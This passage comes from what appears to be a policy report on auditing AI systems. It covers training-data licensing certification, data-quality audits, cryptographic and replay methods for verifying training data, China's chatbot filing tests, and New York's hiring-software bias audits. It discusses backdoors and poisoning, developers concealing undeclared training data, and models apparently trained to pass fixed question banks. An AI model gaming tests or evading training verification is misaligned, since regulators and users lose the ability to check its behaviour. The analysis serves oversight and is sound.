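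Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, every item of training data must fall into one of four categories:

- a party with the necessary rights supplied it for training, under a contract;
- it has an open licence that suits the use;
- it is in the public domain worldwide;
- the developer owns it outright.

The same rule applies to any outside model the company builds on and any model that generated its synthetic data. The company also needs a robust process for checking its suppliers' rights to the data and recording which data went into each training run.

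Applicants fill in a short form, then describe their data and internal processes in writing. Fairly Trained reviews the submission, sometimes asks for more information, and re-evaluates the certificate every year. A company with revenue under $100,000 pays $150 to apply and $500 a year, while one with more than $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year.

The certificate relies heavily on the applicant's word. Newton-Rex called the process largely "trust-based" in an early 2024 interview for Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, and said that Fairly Trained did not inspect companies' systems. He thought this was adequate for now because companies that train on unlicensed work are "pretty open about it". That was a fair point in 2024, but companies will gain more by lying as customers come to care more about the certificate.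 A process based on trust also doesn't catch honest mistakes, such as buying pictures from a stock library whose contributors didn't own them.

After certification, the company is still the main source of information. According to Fairly Trained's *FAQs*, holders should report any change in their practices that would make them lose the certificate. Fairly Trained can also withdraw it if new information emerges.

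Fairly Trained counts a licence from a record label or stock library as consent, even if nobody asked the musicians or photographers. It acknowledges that creators disagree about this. Its supporters at launch included Universal Music Group and the Association of American Publishers, whose members earn money from licences. Their interest in licensing should make Fairly Trained strict about scraped data, but gives it less reason to ask whether a label consulted its artists.

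The certificate can cover a whole company, one product or one model. Certifying single models caused some confusion, because one product often contains several. An image generator may use one model to interpret the user's words and two others to produce the picture, each trained on different data. Since August 2024, according to Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*, companies with a certificate for a single model get a different badge and must tell users which parts of their system the certificate doesn't cover.

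Nine companies held the certificate at launch, all in images, music or singing. Newton-Rex said then that he knew of no large language model that could qualify. Two months later, Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* named one, KL3M from 273 Ventures, and four other newcomers. In December 2025, Fairly Trained listed 13 holders of the Licensed Model certificate. These were the original nine and the five newcomers, minus the image generator BRIA, which may simply not have renewed. All of them except KL3M worked in music or sound.

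Fairly Trained was still open in October 2026 but had not added the certificates it had planned. Its income is probably modest. Even if all 13 holders paid the top rate, annual fees would total $78,000, which wouldn't pay for many auditor visits.

### What a fuller audit examines

Permission is only one of the things an auditor could check about training data.

| Subject | A typical check |
|---|---|
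| Origin and rights | Trace items to their source and read the licence there |
| Selection | Find out who or what chose the items, and search for material that should have been left out |
| Labels | Have other people label a sample again, then compare |
| Coverage of the intended users | Compare the mix of people in the data with the mix expected in use |
| Leakage | Search the training data for test items or near-copies of them |

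Outside researchers have made most of these checks on public data sets, and often found problems that the makers had missed.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text data sets (Longpre, Mahari et al., *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). The team traced each data set through papers and code repositories to its creators and recorded the licence they had chosen. It found that licences on popular hosting sites were missing more than 70% of the time, with error rates above 50%. Its own tracing reduced the share with no known licence to about 30%. A developer who relied on the hosting sites could therefore have unknowingly given Fairly Trained a wrong answer.

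The team released a free tool for looking up the corrected licences. In 2024 the team examined 14,000 websites and found that permission also changes over time. Within a year, owners had closed off more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. An auditor therefore needs to know when the developer collected each item.

Even a careful auditor can't look up the copyright in every work. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote in Techdirt's *ai training* pages in June 2026 that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works. Software companies can also register code without revealing it. The foundation was opposing a Californian bill on disclosing training data, but a certifier would face the same difficulty.

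LAION-5B is a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned pictures on the web. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the list automatically and filtered it for illegal content before releasing it. Stability AI and others trained image generators on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an audit that looked for images of child sexual abuse in the data set.

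Thiel started with images that LAION's software had scored as very probably unsafe. He compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, then looked for more using classifiers and similarity searches. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working and the lists of known images are incomplete.

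About one picture in 1.8 million is a suspected case. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to check about 5.4 million random pictures for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random sampling, on which China's filing rules partly rely, would almost certainly have missed them, so Thiel was right to search where they were most likely to be.

LAION withdrew the collection at once and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. The new version could not change models already trained on the old one. Screening also has a more basic limit. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

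In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked the labels in ten of the most widely used test sets. They trained models to predict each item's label without having seen that item, and flagged items where a model confidently preferred another label. Paid workers then reviewed the flagged items and agreed that the original label was wrong for 51% of them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing.

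Label errors at this rate could distort the result of TÜV Austria's acceptance test, which allows 38 errors in 1,000 cases when the limit is 5%. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system would appear to make about 60 errors and fail. If 3.3% are wrong, a perfect system would usually pass, but one with a true error rate of 1% would appear to make about 43 errors, more than the test allows.

Northcutt and colleagues published corrected labels and the software they used to find the errors. They also found that larger models were more likely to reproduce these errors, so a buyer who compares scores on uncorrected labels may choose the wrong model.

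**Coverage of the intended users.** Buolamwini and Gebru found in *Gender Shades* (2018) that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of faces and 86% of another. They assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 people and used it to test three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The companies' training data was private, so the audit could not show whether a similar imbalance had caused the errors. All three companies soon released more accurate versions.

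Leaks of test data into training data are harder to fix in language models than in the pneumonia detector. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for passages that also appeared in the model's tests. A bug in the filter left some of them in, and OpenAI decided that retraining the model would cost too much. An auditor should therefore look for leaks before training. Searching for matching text also misses translations and paraphrases of test questions.

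### ISO/IEC 5259

The international standards series ISO/IEC 5259 turns much of this into requirements. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, traceability, balance, diversity and representativeness. The final draft, ISO/IEC (2024), lets each organisation choose which characteristics and measures to use, and the criteria for acceptable data can be "quantitative or qualitative".

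Companies get certified against Part 3, which covers how an organisation manages its data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) covers eight stages, from the first idea through acquisition and preparation to disposal of the data. Among other things, the organisation must document its work, keep records of its staff's skills, and have a process for resolving problems with the data. It may resolve a problem by narrowing the project, much as a company with an LNE certificate may exclude conditions that its data don't cover. Part 3 "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics", and the organisation sets its own requirements for the data.

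The Swiss inspection company SGS issued the first ISO/IEC 5259-3 certificate to AI Clearing, which analyses infrastructure projects, according to SGS's *World’s First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management* (2025). The auditors reviewed how AI Clearing acquires and labels data, what it measures, whether it can trace its data sets, and how it uses quality checks in development and improves them.

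Those are sensible subjects, but SGS published no results. It said AI Clearing had more than 15 million labelled data points in 2023 but gave no error rate. If 3.3% of those labels were wrong, as in the ten test sets, there would be about 500,000 mistakes. AI Clearing's error rate may be far lower, but a customer can't tell from the certificate. SGS also sells training and a "gap assessment" before the audit, as its *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification* shows, so it has the same conflict of interest as LNE.

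### Checking that the declared data is the data used

A developer could give the auditor a clean data set and conceal the rest of the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof-of-training-data", a procedure that shows an outside verifier which data produced a model.

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier repeats only small parts of the training. A government that repeated the whole training for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

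The developer has to prepare before training. A program computes a hash of every item of data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the item changes at all. It then combines the hashes with a number r that the developer picks:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The result, s, determines the network's random starting weights and the order of the training data. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

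The verifier then works through these steps:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model under audit.
2. Compute s again from the declared data, and check that the starting weights match.
3. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, take 1% of the declared data and test whether the model has just learned from it.
4. Mark segments where the weights or the errors on held-out data change abruptly, or where some of the declared data seems to be missing.
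5. Mark a few more segments at random.
6. Retrain the marked segments, each from its preceding checkpoint, and compare the results with the developer's. Small differences are normal because of hardware noise.

The hashes stop a developer from inventing a convenient data set after training. Changing one item changes s, and the starting weights and data order that result from the new s no longer match the checkpoints.

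Step 3 depends on a habit of neural networks, which briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for an item d and weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

where loss is the model's prediction error. M rises just after the model trains on d and then fades. The verifier calculates the rise for each sampled item and compares it with the median rise across the whole data set. If the model did not train on those items in that segment, about half should exceed the median. Out of 100 items, 60 or more would do so by luck only about 3% of the time.

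Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The tests detected simulated developers who joined two training runs together, made up intermediate checkpoints, or skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment.

The new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. They sample 1% of the data and calculate the loss four times for each sampled item. Each calculation takes about a third of the work of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3. Retraining would add to this. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating just one would take 5.6% of the original computation, more than four times as much as all the tests. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's confidential data and weights.

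The main gap is undeclared data, because the verifier can't test whether a model has learned items that nobody has disclosed. Only retraining can confirm that the developer added something. A large addition to one segment makes the weights change more than usual, so the verifier can see which segment to retrain. A modest addition may not change them enough to notice, and if it affects one segment of 18 and the verifier retrains two at random, the chance of catching it is only 11%.

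Choi and colleagues accept that the protocol therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour. It could not enforce Fairly Trained's rule, because a single unlicensed song breaks that rule. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model produces it during training. This limitation is more serious now than in 2023, because developers of the leading models use reinforcement learning heavily.

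### Later methods

Later researchers have tried to check training as it happens. With *PoTS* (2025), an auditor compares individual training steps with the declared recipe. Checking a step takes a third as long as running it. The method targets backdoors and can detect one at the step where the attacker inserts it.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) recorded a fingerprint of the model's weights at every training step and replayed a random 1% of the steps. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, they detected added, removed and substituted data in amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' tests could not reliably detect the added data. For the largest model, the method increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

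The replays are much better at catching repeated cheating than a single instance. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a developer who tampers with 300 steps has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that none of them is replayed, compared with about 90% for one who tampers with ten. The practical version also runs a disguised program on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it.

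Cryptography could remove the need for that assumption, and for handing over secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the hidden data, including whether it contains copyrighted works, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). That is close to what Fairly Trained would need. But ZkAudit's demonstrations used an image classifier and a recommendation model, which are far simpler to train than a chatbot.

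Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the full training process of a large language model requires too much computation. In their system, the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses test sequences, following the same principle as Nessler and colleagues' acceptance test. The developer then proves how well the model scores on those sequences. For the operations they measured, producing a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But the proof covers only the model's score, so a developer that had trained on pirated books could still pass.

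## China's generative AI filing: sampled training data and fixed question banks

Under rules issued in 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess its training data and the model's answers, send the results to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and wait for the CAC to accept the filing. A technical standard sets pass marks for the main steps, which neither LNE nor AIUC does.

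### Who files and who assesses

The rules cover services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes most chatbots and image generators open to the public. An app that simply calls someone else's filed model only has to register with a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 apps registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS, gives the November 2025 figures as 611 and 306, so the number of filed services doubled in about a year.

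TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version of the standard, TC260-003, in 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, under the same title in 2025, and it took effect that November. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the new version and, like Axionable in France, then had to meet requirements they had helped write.

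The 2024 version lets the provider do the assessment itself or hire a third party, for which it sets no qualifications. If the provider does the assessment itself, the report must be signed by its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. The report records whether the service conforms to each provision. If the service misses some provisions, the overall conclusion is that it "partially" meets the requirements, and the provider must explain why.

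This is a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, unless the provider pays for an outside one. The CAC then tests the model before launch. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, therefore calls compliance with the standard necessary but not sufficient.

### The pass marks

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
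|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | No size given | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, read by people | At least 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | At least 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by people | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% acceptable |
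| Answers, judged by software | At least 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it must not refuse | At least 300 from a second bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly in sensitive uses such as medicine.

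Only the 5% limit for sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text of the 2025 standard. The other figures are now in an appendix of "reference" methods, although the 2024 version included the sample sizes and pass marks in its requirements. A company that wants quick acceptance will probably follow the appendix anyway.

### What 4,000 items say about a billion

Suppose a company has a billion text documents. Its staff read 4,000 chosen at random and find 160 unacceptable, the maximum allowed. The best estimate for the whole corpus is then 4%, or 40 million documents, and with 95% confidence the true share is below about 4.6%. The size of the corpus hardly affects that margin, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate how often a common problem occurs.

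A sample of 4,000 documents is unlikely to catch rare content. If the readers find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/4,000, or 0.075%, on the share of bad documents, so a corpus of a billion could still contain up to 750,000 of them. If one document in a million contains working instructions for a weapon, the corpus holds a thousand such documents, and the chance that the readers see at least one is 0.4%.

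The software scan covers far more: a tenth of the corpus, or 100 million documents, which would include about 100 of the thousand. Sampling error is negligible at that size, but the scan finds only what its keywords and classifiers can detect. If they miss half of the unacceptable documents, a corpus in which 4% of documents are unacceptable appears to have 2% and passes. Even if the software found all 100, they would barely change a pass rate calculated over 100 million documents. Finding rare content requires a targeted search, like Thiel's of LAION-5B.

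The standard also requires providers to filter all their training data, not just the sample, and to inspect the model regularly for backdoors.

The rule on sources has a different weakness, which is that the standard sets no minimum sample size for each source. Suppose 10% of a website's pages are unacceptable. If the company checks 20 pages and accepts the site when at most one is bad, the site passes 39% of the time. With a sample of 1,000 pages, it would almost never pass.

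The appendix is far stricter about personal information. The assessor checks 4,000 items, and the corpus fails if even one contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal basis. If 0.1% of the items in a corpus broke this rule, it would fail about 98% of the time. A company training on web pages would be very unlikely to pass unless the other legal bases cover most of what it collects. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

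### The question banks

Each provider builds its own bank of 2,000 questions rather than using an official national set. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others, and the provider must update it at least monthly. The test applies to the model's output before any filter changes it.

Like FIDO's limits on accepted fakes, the 90% mark does not account for sampling error. A model that scores exactly 90% on 1,000 questions could have a true failure rate of almost 12% on similar questions.

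A more serious problem is that the 90% pass mark applies to the average over all the risks. Suppose a provider's bank has 2,000 questions, with only the minimum of 20 for each of the seven violations of personal rights, which include defamation and breaches of privacy. A random draw of 1,000 questions would then include about 70 of these 140. A model that failed all 70 would still score 93% if it answered everything else acceptably. FIDO avoids this by setting a limit for each type of fake.

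The paired refusal tests are better designed. A model that declines everything would pass the test of questions it should refuse but fail the test of questions it should answer, much as a face scanner that rejects everybody fails FIDO's test with genuine users. The questions it must not refuse have to cover China's political system, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by blocking every question about politics. But the developer decides which questions go in which bank, so it can put a question it expects trouble with among those to refuse.

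### In practice

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the most detailed account of the review, based on Bit Wise's 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers said that companies give the authorities test accounts and may have to fine-tune a model several times before the CAC is satisfied with its behavior. Some said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, which they didn't name. The procedure kept changing, and the lawyers' accounts sometimes contradicted each other.

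Local officials ask the models many questions about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in NBC Chicago's *Socialist AI*. The review also covers training data and safety processes, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. The CAC seems to expect much more than the standard's minimum. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, about half of them political.

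Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many companies merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators treat registration like licensing by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. The lawyers' account supports Sheehan, since a public service can't launch until the CAC accepts it.

Nobody outside the CAC knows the rejection rate, because the agency publishes only successful filings. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* puts a typical review at two to five months and says starting again after a refusal could stretch the process to a year.

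The article's writer posed as a student start-up and asked for help from vendors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, who quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One offered to write all the filing documents in 15 working days while the start-up improved its model, with a full refund if the CAC rejected the application. Those terms give the vendor a strong incentive to make the documents look good. Larger firms such as RealAI offer real adversarial testing, but a buyer can't tell from the CAC's list which kind of help a company had.

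The list also shows little about updates. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, it tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The standard requires providers to repeat their own assessment after important updates, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

### Political criteria and how the models answer

The sampling and the paired refusal tests do not depend on the political criteria, so a regulator elsewhere could keep both and replace the list of risks with one about medical advice, for example. Under China's list, though, an accurate answer about a dissident may count as harming the national image, so a model can score better by withholding the truth.

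In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models in 100 separate conversations each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

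The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general technical weakness is an unlikely explanation. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves regulation caused the refusals. Censored training data probably contributes too, though the models also refused often in English.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that differed only in the country concerned. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government, but they also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising. The models that refused most were not the hardest to get around, so a 95% refusal rate on a question bank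 is weak evidence of how a model will respond to users who try several wordings.

Researchers outside China told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm, according to the extract in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. The filing gives much less attention to the most dangerous uses. In its 2024 version, TC260 told providers to watch for deceptive or self-replicating AI and for help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for them, and the list of 31 risks does not name them.

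### Comparable scores or rehearsed ones

With fixed thresholds, a start-up knows how many documents to read and how many questions to ask, and an official reviewing hundreds of reports can quickly see which ones fall short. Fixed thresholds also make it harder for a company to choose a lenient target after seeing its results.

The scores are less comparable than the thresholds because each provider writes its own questions and judges its own answers. A model that gets 97% on easy questions can be worse than one that gets 91% on hard ones. Comparing the two properly would take a common set of questions and judges who don't work for either provider.

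The provider also knows the questions in advance. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. That bank has a different name from the assessment bank, but the standard doesn't require the provider to keep the two separate. Nessler and colleagues reject this kind of fixed test set for certification. The monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones. Agencies now prepare chatbots for the test, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*.

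Outside tests give some reason to suspect that models are trained to pass the official test. In *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), the best Chinese model tested refused only 70% of the risky questions, far below the 95% that the standard requires. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four newer ones and found unsafe answers at rates from 11% for Qwen3.5 to 28% for Kimi-K2.5, all above the 10% that the standard allows. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest rate even though it refused 32% of the questions. But many of the questions were adversarially reworded, which makes them harder than those in a plain question bank, so the lower scores don't prove that anyone trained to the test.

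A better check would test a filed model on both its provider's question bank and a new set written to the same specification by people outside the company. If the model did much worse on the new set, the most likely reason would be that it had been prepared for the questions in the bank. The CAC's tests may already work this way, since applicants don't write the questions. However, a company that goes through several rounds of testing, or an agency with many clients, can learn what officials tend to ask. The CAC doesn't publish its questions or the models' scores.

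## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that rely on hiring software to have an outside auditor measure every year whether it favours one sex or some races over others. Employers must publish the figures on their websites, but the law sets no minimum, so no result counts as a fail. China's internet regulator, by contrast, sets pass marks for chatbots but doesn't publish their scores.

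### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law 38 to 4 in November 2021, according to Fortune (2021). The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the working details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), after two earlier drafts.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar statistics to give a candidate a score, tag, rank or recommendation. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, counts it for more than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview and experience 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally.

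An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it audited within the past year. It must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool, and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool to assess them. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, though the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

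The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or hold a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor. The city doesn't require auditors to be accredited or registered, though California has since taken up the idea of such a requirement.

### The impact ratio

The central figure is the impact ratio:

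impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

The federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long used the same calculation. Under their four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The ratio in the example is below 0.8, and selecting three more women would have raised it to exactly 0.8. The guideline is only a rule of thumb. An employer with a low ratio can try to justify its procedure, and one with a high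 ratio can still lose a discrimination case. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The rule doesn't require a margin of error either. With the numbers above, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.01, so chance could just about explain the whole gap. The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures but often leaves the smallest groups without a ratio.

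When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. The audit can therefore miss disparities in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, which the published audit would not include.

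### Which data the auditor may use

By default, an audit uses historical data from the tool's use on real candidates. Several employers that use the same tool can pool their data and share one audit, as long as each contributes any data it has. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data.

Pooling data can hide a bad result at one employer. An employer's settings might lead the tool to select 40% of its 100 male applicants and 10% of its 100 female applicants, a ratio of 0.25. If those applicants are included in a pool of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the tool selects 40% of everyone else, the pooled ratio is 0.985.

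If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which can be invented. The summary must explain why test data was used and where it came from. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with enough of them the impact ratio will be close to 1 whatever the tool does.

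Invented data can be a good way to test software. Villani's auditors would have fed invented, matched CVs to the website and recorded what it did. An auditor who invents the software's scores instead of its inputs does not test the software.

Missing information about candidates is more common. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor only has to report how many. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

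s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x),

depending on how many of the unknowns belong to the group and how they fared. Add 40 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example. If all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/190 and the ratio 0.59. If all were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.12. In the published audits, 83% lacked such information for some applicants, and in the worst case 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

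Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let auditors exclude certain periods from the data if they disclose the exclusion, and leave open how auditors get access to the tool and interpret what they find.

### What the ratio leaves out

The biggest omission is validity, meaning whether the tool's scores are related to job performance. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would have an impact ratio near 1 but be useless. In federal practice, a ratio below 0.8 raises the question of whether the employer can justify the procedure, which the New York audit doesn't address.

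The audits also omit disability and age, which critics were already objecting to in November 2021. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, one of the best-known cases about hiring software, alleges discrimination by age and disability as well as race. A Workday customer in New York could publish a flawless audit that had no bearing on the age and disability claims.

### Few audits, mostly good results

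For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Cornell University and elsewhere tried to find out how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, for up to 30 minutes each.

| Employers | Number | Audit report found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
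| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study can't show that the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software has too little influence on hiring decisions to be covered. It might also have hidden the report well, or sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

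The published reports looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but some employers seem to have withheld bad results. In *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), a companion study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. The auditors were speaking from memory and have a business interest in more auditing, but it makes financial sense for a client to withhold a bad result. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win more than that.

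In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is not far from what the earlier rate of 9 low ratios in 386 would produce. An audit like the department's worked example contains 23 ratios, and if each were independently below 0.8 at that rate, 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio in a long table is therefore weak evidence against a tool.

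The reports were of poor quality. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the definition, and 86% didn't give the date when the employer began using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue.

### Audit-washing

Critics call it "audit-washing" when an audit makes a product look trustworthy without examining what matters. Gerchick and colleagues found several possible examples. One audit that relied purely on test data showed its results on an all-green dashboard. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't seem to include the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor passed tools that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, although the law doesn't define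 a passing result. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

The charge is fair in those cases, and the lack of a pass mark makes them easier to produce, since each auditor can decide what "passed" means. But outsiders could catch them only because the law requires employers to publish figures, which customers of a firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 5259-3 usually don't get.

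### One problem or seventeen

The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received two in two years (Hoodline, 2026). The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025.

The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, with test complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Most rejected candidates also have no way of knowing that software scored them, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers comply.

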